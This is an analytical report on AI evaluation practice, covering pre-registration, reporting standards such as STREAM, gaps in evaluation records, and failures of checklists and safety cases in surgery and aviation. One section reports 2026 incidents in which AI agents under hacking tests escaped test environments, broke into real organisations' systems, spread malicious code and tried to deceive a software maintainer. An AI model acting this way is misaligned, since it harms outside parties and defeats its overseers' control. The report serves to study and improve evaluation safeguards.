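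A team could also hash 20 plans with different pass marks and reveal only the one that fits the result. Conventional registries have some defences against this. According to Thomas and her colleagues, AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period. A hash registry would need a similar defence, such as a rule that teams must eventually reveal every plan they hash.

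PRML has no standard way yet to connect a plan with the run that followed it, and its developer wants $13,000 to build one. Such a link would help readers check that the published result came from the registered procedure, but it wouldn't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run. A complete query log from an independent host would be better evidence, provided the team had no other copy of the model.

The developer also publicly committed to stop developing his own project unless it attracted real users by 1 December 2026. He later moved the deadline to 1 February 2027, made the test easier to pass, and posted a correction disclosing both changes. He had made them in his private records before he updated the page, and outsiders know this only because he told them.

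## Reporting standards and how few evaluations meet them

Readers can check whether a team followed its registered plan only if the final report gives enough detail. Reporting standards specify what that report must contain, but they apply too late to repair a bad design. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, but the test covers only facts from an introductory textbook. Under a good reporting standard, the developer would publish a sample question, and a virologist could see that the test was too easy, but the score still wouldn't show whether the model could help.

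A standard might improve the next test, because a developer that expects to publish a sample question has a reason to write better ones.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for model reports, which is another name for system cards. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

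- threat relevance, including the danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and a sample question with an answer
- test construction and grading, including the number of questions and how closely human graders agreed
- elicitation, including the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- performance, including the margin of error and the number of runs
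- baselines, such as how well human experts did on the same test
- interpretation, including what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion, whether the developer registered that condition in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

A model report gets partial credit for a criterion if it contains everything STREAM lists as the minimum, and full credit if it also contains all or most of a longer list. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test or of the developer's conclusions about risk.

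Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about how to make a weapon. STREAM allows a developer to leave these out if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. This is better than accepting the developer's word that the details are sensitive, though the public has to trust the third party.

### How three model reports scored

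In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. Before finalising the scores, they invited the companies to object.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partially |
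|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. The counts are also generous, since partial credit counts the same as full credit.

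Reed and colleagues then combined the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports. Even this composite fully met only 8 of the 23 criteria and partially met another 8, and none of the reports met the other 7. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion. The last omission is particularly serious because a developer that hasn't said what result would change its conclusion can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

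Other gaps would be easy to fill. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test but left out the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores but not labelled confidence intervals.

The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show how developers' reports compare with the standard now. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests that most others would have scored lower.

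Missing information can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

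### Forms that people have to fill in

STREAM covers one kind of danger, while *Eval Factsheets* (2025), by Florian Bordes and four colleagues, offers a questionnaire for AI evaluations in general. Its five sections cover context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Bordes and his colleagues completed it for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark; HumanEval, which checks code by running it; and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. These examples show that one form can describe very different tests, but they don't show whether other evaluators will fill it in.

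*Evaluation Cards* describes earlier forms and checklists as burdensome and notes that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. Avijit Ghosh, Anka Reuel and their colleagues therefore built software that fills in most of a card from existing databases.

### How the team chose what a card should contain

The team began with a preregistered systematic review. It found 748 sources through database searches, an AI search tool, citations and experts' suggestions, and kept 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025. From these it extracted 730 recommendations and other points about evaluation. Two reviewers classified each one independently and agreed closely.

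The selection may favour work that established evaluators already knew. All 27 of the experts' suggestions passed the first screening, compared with 42 of the 612 papers from one database search. The team acknowledges that its extra sources could have biased the review towards mainstream work.

The team grouped the recommendations, compared the groups with existing evaluation frameworks, and revised the result after expert comments. The final list covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. The team intended the list for a later Delphi exercise, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. No original publication of those ratings had turned up by October 2026, so the list shows what people have recommended but not how strongly experts support each item.

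The team also interviewed about a dozen evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised the problem of reproducing results, while the policy staff wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. Readers can therefore switch between a detailed research view and a plain-language summary.

### What a card shows

Each card has four "signals":

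- **Reproducibility** shows whether the record includes two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it must also include the evaluation plan and limits.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields that contain information, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations.
- **Provenance** shows whether the score came from the model's developer or someone else.
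- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5 percentage points between setups or organisations.

If the settings are missing, the research view lists them as missing, and the summary includes a note that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The cards give no overall grade or pass mark.

They also let readers trace a headline number to the part of a test it came from. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on a benchmark called MATH, when the score refers only to the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500. A reader who saw only the claim might reasonably assume that the score covered the whole benchmark.

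### What 102,000 results left out

By June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Of 50,461 records, each covering one combination of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed for reproducibility. For GPT-5, only 11 of 213 results had both basic settings.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did, though outsiders also left out most of them. In 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

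Some of these settings may be public but missing from the database, which draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and voluntary contributions. For example, a developer could report the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the record. The 96.5% therefore describes only the collected records, and probably overstates how much developers and evaluators leave unpublished.

The figure for completeness calls for even more caution, because it is mostly evidence of gaps in the database rather than of poor documentation by benchmark developers. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. But the software takes most of its benchmark descriptions from a separate set of automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a matching card scored 93% and the others scored 11%. Because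 two thirds of all the benchmarks had no matching card, the median falls among them. A benchmark with a detailed forty-page paper could score about 11% simply because the database had no card for it.

Independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The software could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of them. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

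Some of these differences may be false alarms. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, the software matched only 77.4% to the right benchmark, so it may sometimes compare scores from different tests. The 5-point threshold also doesn't account for random variation. On a 30-question test, a difference of two answers exceeds it.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. They concluded that the evaluators had used different harnesses.

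### The empty pre-registration field

The pre-registration field in *Evaluation Cards* is empty for every benchmark, as the developer of PRML said, but this is not strong evidence that hardly anybody registers an evaluation plan.

The software fills in cards from databases of benchmark descriptions and test results, and neither type of database has a field for pre-registrations. The cards leave advance commitments to registration systems, so their pre-registration field would probably have been empty even if half the benchmarks had registered plans. The only other field with a rate of 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, which also relies on volunteered information.

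The empty field therefore shows only that the database contained no links. It can't show that evaluators don't register their plans, or even that they register them without reporting it. To measure how often evaluators register plans, someone would have to search the registries and ask evaluators about private registrations.

The three model reports that Reed and colleagues read are better evidence about disclosure, though the sample is tiny. None stated a specific result that would have disproved its conclusions, so readers had no such condition to look up in a registry.

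### What to publish and what to withhold

The Canadian government published advice on disclosure as part of a series by members of the International Network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should report:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model or system and its settings
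- the uncertainty and limits of the results, with confidence intervals in nearly all cases
- any conflicts of interest

The last item is easy to overlook. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for money or future access to models, and readers can't take this into account unless they know about it.

Evaluators should withhold some information from the public, including dangerous technical details and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. They should also withhold some test questions, because developers may train later models on published ones, deliberately or not. Withholding only a few isn't enough, since a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. ISED suggests that evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion, but it doesn't give a figure.

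Keeping test questions private makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, for example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recall of facts. A sample question would have helped them a great deal while revealing very little of the test.

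ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. This is sensible, but it leaves evaluators to decide much of what each group sees, and they may classify a detail as sensitive because it is embarrassing. STREAM's requirement for a third-party statement is stricter and protects readers better.

### False reassurance and outside scrutiny

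Carro and colleagues' warning that factsheets can give a false sense of quality applies to all these schemes. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, a practice it calls "safetywashing". The decision not to award grades should help, but the team admits that it can't fully prevent this. A company can still put "93% complete" in a press release, and few readers will ask what was complete. (Completed checklists have already misled people in other fields.)

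The main counterargument, which ISED makes, is that outsiders can find faults only in what they can see. The virology test is a good example. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59%, so o3 seemed no better. But OpenAI also disclosed that the models had to pick only one correct answer to each question. After the report was published, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which models must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed a recommendation that didn't exist yet, but its disclosure of the format helped outsiders understand why the first result was misleading.

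Disclosure alone didn't settle the matter, so SecureBio had to test both models again. It could do this because it had the questions, the expertise and access to the models. Most published scores aren't checked this way. In one large database, only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so developers can usually expect that nobody will publish a second result.

Disclosure also does little against deliberate fraud, because a company willing to rig a test can also lie on the reporting form. That includes fraud like Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning to the AI industry.

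On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger, as long as nobody treats a completed form as a judgment of the test's quality. Stricter forms may not help, since ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming. A developer that knows it will get credit for stating the number of runs may state it and put no more thought into the test.

Even an honest and complete form describes only the tests the developer chose to report. A registered plan that listed every test in advance would reveal any that the developer left out. Carro and colleagues present PREP-Eval as a complement to model cards and factsheets, and the combination would be most useful for finding these omissions.

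## When a completed checklist missed the danger

A completed checklist can mislead people even if everyone who filled it in was honest. Suppose an evaluator is about to test how well an AI agent can break into computers. One line on the checklist reads "test environment sealed off from the internet", and somebody ticks it. The tick doesn't show whether that person spent an hour trying to reach the internet from inside the environment or asked a colleague who thought it was sealed.

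A long form may well contain an error even when each tick is very likely to be right. If each tick on a 40-item form has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 40 will be right only about 45% of the time (0.98^40 = 0.446).

A reader can spot a skipped item by its blank box, but there is no box for a danger that nobody put on the form. If the form has no item about what the agent might do to strangers' computers, the evaluator can tick every box without ever thinking about it.

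Checklists also affect how people spend their time. Confirming that a contract is in place takes a minute, while imagining how a new model might misbehave could take a week without completing any item on the list, so a team with a deadline will tend to put it off. Once the checklist is filled in, people who weren't involved may take it as a finding that the test is safe, although it shows only that someone went through the items. Audit standards require criteria to be complete, but somebody still has to work out what a complete list would contain.

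### The surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization launched a 19-item safety checklist for operating theatres. Staff stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

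Health authorities in England and Wales required hospitals to use the checklist in January 2009, the month the study came out. Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt it, which let researchers see how it worked in ordinary practice. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute-care hospital in the province when it had started using the checklist. They used administrative records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

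| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complication rate | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The Ontario rates allow for differences between the patients in the two periods. Neither change was statistically significant, but news reports that the checklist had failed went a little too far. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. If the small difference in death rates was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth having. But the interval rules out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

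Ontario's hospitals had reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* explains that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted these figures. Ticking the boxes is easier than getting a busy surgeon to stop and listen, and Leape thought it more likely that many teams weren't really using the checklist.

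There are other explanations. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already below the rate the eight hospitals reached after it, so there was less room for improvement. The earlier result may also overstate the benefit, because it rests on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, with no comparison group, at hospitals where staff knew researchers were collecting data. Three months may not be long enough for a surgical team to change its habits.

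Later studies haven't settled the matter. A review of 25 of them is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations, the hospital showed its staff a training video and held teaching sessions, but deaths and complications fell only slightly. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit. In an American study of 6,935 operations, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections overall barely changed and deaths didn't fall. The researchers compared infections in seven kinds of surgery, and seven independent comparisons would have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck alone.

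In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but their patients did about as well as before. They asked in their subtitle whether checklists had been "Overpromised or Underdelivered", and the answer is probably some of both. The Ontario data can't distinguish a checklist that doesn't work from one that people didn't use properly. This matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a completed form, because whatever the reason, the compliance figures were a poor guide to whether surgery had become safer.

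### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Writing one should take more thought than completing a checklist, because the writers have to explain why each danger is under control.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod's makers had finished a safety case for it about 18 months earlier.

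The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) explains that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors.

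He also wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers". It did list the danger that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed it properly. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one, but gave the ministry the misleading impression that the job was done. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work but supported it without reading BAE's reports, which had many blanks.

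Haddon-Cave traced this carelessness to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who think they already know the answer have little reason to investigate, so the safety case became a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The ministry had contracted out much of the work and simply accepted that BAE had completed it, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

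An inquiry into one accident has some of the weaknesses of a study without a comparison group. After a fire, it is easy to see which entries mattered, and nobody counts the aircraft that had sloppy safety cases but never crashed. But Haddon-Cave's objections to unread reports and unclassified hazards didn't depend on hindsight.

He thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably because people asked to write about safety will look for reassurance instead of risks. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to a presentation by the military aviation regulator it set up in 2010 (UK MAA, 2014). Haddon-Cave also wanted people to use fewer PowerPoint slides because, as he explained in a later speech, they lead an audience to watch rather than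 think (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

### Agents that attacked real targets

A model that cheats can make its test score meaningless, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cheating usually does no damage outside the test. In the summer of 2026, however, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real targets during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. OpenAI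 concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

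All six runs used test environments from an outside evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do under realistic conditions. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though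 it acknowledged that some attempts came close to succeeding.

None of the three organisations has published a checklist completed before these tests, so the incidents aren't direct evidence about checklists, but they do show how one could have failed.

Anthropic's case is the closest to a wrongly ticked box. Both companies believed that the environment was sealed, and would probably have confidently answered yes on a form that merely asked whether it was. At AISI, someone had weighed the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models. AISI admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A correct answer can become wrong a year later without anything on the form showing that it is out of date.

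In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes, "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. The drive may well have been worthwhile, but the hundreds of criteria that teams met didn't cover evaluations, so meeting them gave no protection there.

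Small pilots wouldn't have helped much at Anthropic either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a pilot of 50 runs drawn at random would almost certainly have included none of them. Anthropic generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts after a test. If it had drawn 10% of these runs at random, the chance of missing all six would have been 0.9^6, or about 53%.

### The risks that PREP-Eval lists

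A team using PREP-Eval to plan one of these tests would have had to list the test's risks. Carro and colleagues give delays, lost funding, poor data and inconclusive results as examples. All four are problems for the evaluators, not for anyone outside.

Carro and colleagues explicitly leave the list of risks open and ask teams to document "each possible risk". They also ask teams to record legal and ethical constraints, which might lead someone to think about outsiders. A security specialist filling in the form would probably have added the danger of an agent attacking a real company. But a newcomer who sees four examples is likely to write four entries, and the form would then look complete.

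It would be unfair to blame PREP-Eval for not covering incidents that surprised OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. Adding harm to outsiders as a fifth example would be easy now, but it would not address dangers that no one has thought of yet.

### What the evaluators changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. Previously, access was the default for this kind of exercise. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. In July, the alert came from general security monitoring, and only after data had started leaving the system. AISI is also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, because some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. It is reviewing old tests for similar behaviour.

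Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with practices it asks every partner to follow. Environments should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, state what the model may and may not do, and stop any run that breaks the rules. Anthropic admits it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

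Most of this is a longer checklist, but that isn't necessarily a flaw, because several of the new items require a demonstration. For example, before a test begins, partners are supposed to have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision. Doing this properly shows whether the environment is sealed, which partners can't confirm by reading a configuration file that describes only the intended setup.

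Anthropic has also changed what it looks for in models. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The auditing now includes a deliberately faulty task with no permitted solution, to see whether the model stops or tries something it isn't permitted to do.

These measures are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and people can undermine them in familiar ways. When Anthropic's software flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A record that "a human reviewed each warning" would have been accurate, even though some faulty environments stayed in use.

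### What checklists are good for

The case for checklists is still strong where people know the danger but tend to forget it. Pilots have used them since the 1930s. Carro and colleagues argue that detailed task lists prevent omissions or at least make them visible, help teams divide up the work, and let newcomers follow practices that experts follow from memory. For example, a beginner who has never heard of training data leaking into a test won't look for it unless a checklist mentions it.

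Some of the surgical evidence is also encouraging. *Surgical checklists* describes evaluations of the WHO checklist as overwhelmingly positive and cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%, though it also acknowledges problems with how hospitals use the checklist. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that heart surgeons' use of a local checklist at a hospital in Brazil was associated with lower mortality. The study was retrospective, so the causal claim in its title is too strong. Teams may find it easier to complete a checklist when the patient is stable and nobody is in a hurry, and those patients are more likely to survive anyway.

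Anthropic's incidents also support the defence of checklists. The company says that careful checks of internet access before the tests, along with live monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. One checklist item, done properly, might have prevented all three break-ins. The failure was an untested belief about a danger that security staff have known about for decades, and abandoning checklists would make such mistakes more common.

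### Making a checklist harder to fake

The simplest improvement is to ask for a reason where the form now has a checkbox. "Sealed from the internet: yes" gives a reader nothing to question. If the entry instead reads "Priya tried to connect to six outside addresses from the test machine on 3 July, and all six attempts failed", the reader knows who checked, when and how, and can object that six addresses aren't enough or that somebody changed the settings on 5 July.

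No trial seems to have compared written reasons with ticked boxes, so the evidence is indirect. Ontario's experience shows that self-reported compliance figures can mean little. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale that surgical researchers developed in response, which observers use to rate how well a team carries out the checklist. The Nimrod's safety case contained years' worth of writing and still missed the danger, so longer answers help only if they contain evidence and somebody reads them.

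Teams also need time to look for dangers that aren't on the list. Before a test, they could ask people who didn't write the plan how the test might hurt someone, and leave space in the plan for their answers. Afterwards, they could search the records for anything strange, whether or not it affected the score. Anthropic's review is the best evidence for this, because it found three break-ins that Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the victims had all missed. The search wasn't entirely open-ended, because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident and Anthropic knew roughly what to look for. Evaluators have good reason to publish their failures, even when the details are embarrassing, because doing so gives others new items for their lists.

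Outside reviewers can catch problems that insiders have stopped noticing, but only if they examine the work and are free to reject it. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but didn't read the reports. The maintainer who rejected the agent's code had no stake in AISI's test and had full authority over the project.

Outside reviewers also need access to enough of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had started in May, so their analysis is much better evidence of what the agents did that week than of why OpenAI missed the warnings. Anthropic has discussed a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts from Anthropic's own incidents.

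## Assurance processes for a deployed system: Carnegie Mellon's prototype and MITRE's protocol

An AI system can do well in tests and still fail in use. If a housing agency buys a program that ranks applicants by need, the rankings may be accurate, but caseworkers may ignore them, or nobody may be responsible for noticing when they go wrong. A benchmark wouldn't reveal either problem. Carnegie Mellon University and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, have each published a procedure for examining a system together with the people who build and use it. Carnegie Mellon's is a prototype for outside assessors, and MITRE's is an interview protocol for finding risks.

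### What Carnegie Mellon means by assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audits as a major part of assurance but distinguishes the two in three ways. An audit, in the paper's usage, looks for faults in what a system produces, usually after release. Assurance also examines how the team built the system, continues throughout development, and tries to help the team improve.

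The audit profession uses "audit" and "assurance" differently. It treats an audit of a company's accounts as one kind of assurance, whether the practitioner is constructive or punitive. A buyer who sees "independent AI assurance" in a brochure should therefore ask which meaning the seller intends.

Assessors who help an organisation improve can also become less independent of it. In the Carnegie Mellon framework, assessors recommend improvements and check on later visits whether the organisation has made them, so they are partly assessing their own advice. The framework defines "third party" loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. The report template, however, requires assessors to be independent of the organisation.

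Kim and colleagues drew five requirements from the faults they saw in existing tools:

- Cover both process and outcomes, which researchers have mostly studied separately.
- Cover every stage of a project and everyone involved, because many tools concentrate on technical staff and treat users as an afterthought.
- Give clear instructions, because many frameworks stop at broad principles.
- Recommend specific improvements, which is hard when the available standards are vague.
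- Provide evidence that the method is usable and effective. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI had not even suggestive evidence of this.

The first requirement assumes that a better process tends to produce a better system. Kim and colleagues treat this as widely accepted and don't try to prove it. They say that proving it would take long studies in several fields.

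### What the assessor does

The assessor starts by finding a person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix lists these roles down the side and the project's stages across the top, and each cell records how involved that role is at that stage. The cells start blank because involvement varies between projects. The assessor uses the matrix to decide which stages to ask each person about. It could also expose gaps, such as nobody monitoring the system after launch.

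Each role has its own interview script. The assessor asks leaders whether they formally assessed the system's value and what alternatives to AI they considered. Developers explain how they handled missing data, and deployers explain how they would know when to withdraw the model. End-users describe how they turn its output into a decision. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents.

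The assessor then grades the system on 41 topics, using the interviews to grade the process and the documents and other artefacts to grade the outcomes. This is how the grades work for one topic, responding to harm:

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team hasn't considered how to respond | No way to detect harm or switch the model off |
| 2. Basic | The team has considered a few responses, perhaps not including switching the model off | Basic safeguards and a rollback procedure that may be untested |
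| 3. Intermediate | The team has planned for the likeliest and most serious situations | Automatic alerts and a tested rollback procedure |
| 4. Industry-leading | The team has planned for enough different situations | Real-time alerts, a tested rollback procedure and logs of incidents |

Only six of the 41 topics concern testing and validation. A completed PREP-Eval plan and report would be good evidence for those six but would help much less with the rest.

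The final report rates each of five stages, and the system as a whole, from 1 to 4. A stage gets a 1 if lack of access prevents the assessor from grading any one of its topics. Otherwise, the rating depends on the stage's lowest grade, with a 2 for Lagging, a 3 for Basic, and a 4 for Intermediate or above. The whole system gets the rating of its worst stage.

This rule prevents strong results in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another, but it also gives a system with one Lagging grade out of 82 the same overall rating as a system with 82. The rating is also sensitive to mistakes. If an assessor wrongly gives a Lagging grade 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a sound system has a 56% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^82). Kim and colleagues don't report how often two assessors would give the same grades.

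The top rating can also be too generous. It is supposed to mean that a system meets state-of-the-art standards, but Intermediate grades are enough to earn it. For a system's purpose, an Intermediate grade means that the benefit is plausible but may not be realistic.

Readers should therefore look past the headline result to the details the template provides, which are a list of everyone the assessor interviewed (by role), the artefacts reviewed, and all 82 grades. For each Lagging or Basic grade, the organisation also receives a recommendation based on the description of the next grade up.

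### Two systems and six experts

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already dropped. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency, including three end-users. Each interview took one or two hours.

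At the firm, a leader said management had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model would affect people further down the line but had no way to find out. Several teams had worked on that model in turn, and the end-user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

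These findings are useful, but the pilots tested only part of the framework. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they lacked the evidence for the outcome grades, which make up half of the 82. On a plain reading of their rules, both systems would have received the lowest rating for inadequate access, but the paper reports no ratings for either. The researchers had also used the interviews at the firm to help design the grading scheme, so applying it to the same tool wasn't an independent test.

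They didn't interview anyone from the communities the systems affected. One end-user at the agency had struggled with some of the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them.

The researchers also interviewed six experts from financial companies, a car maker and a non-profit. After a presentation of about ten minutes, they asked whether the framework had gaps, how easy it would be to learn, what mistakes assessors might make, and whether it would improve AI systems. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily.

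They also had reservations. Three expected differences in assessors' skills or judgement to cause errors, and one of the three warned that the errors could be severe. One found the framework too general, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A company lawyer couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Such reluctance may be the biggest practical obstacle, since a voluntary process can't protect anyone unless companies take part.

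None of the six had used the framework, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and referrals. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work, so there is some reason for caution about the finding that the world needs more third-party assurance. (NIST provided funding too.)

Two pilots can show that people will complete the interviews and say revealing things, but not how often the framework works. A method that finds the serious problems in only half of systems would still succeed on two systems in a row a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed organisations over time and compared the framework with other approaches.

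### MITRE's six hours of questions

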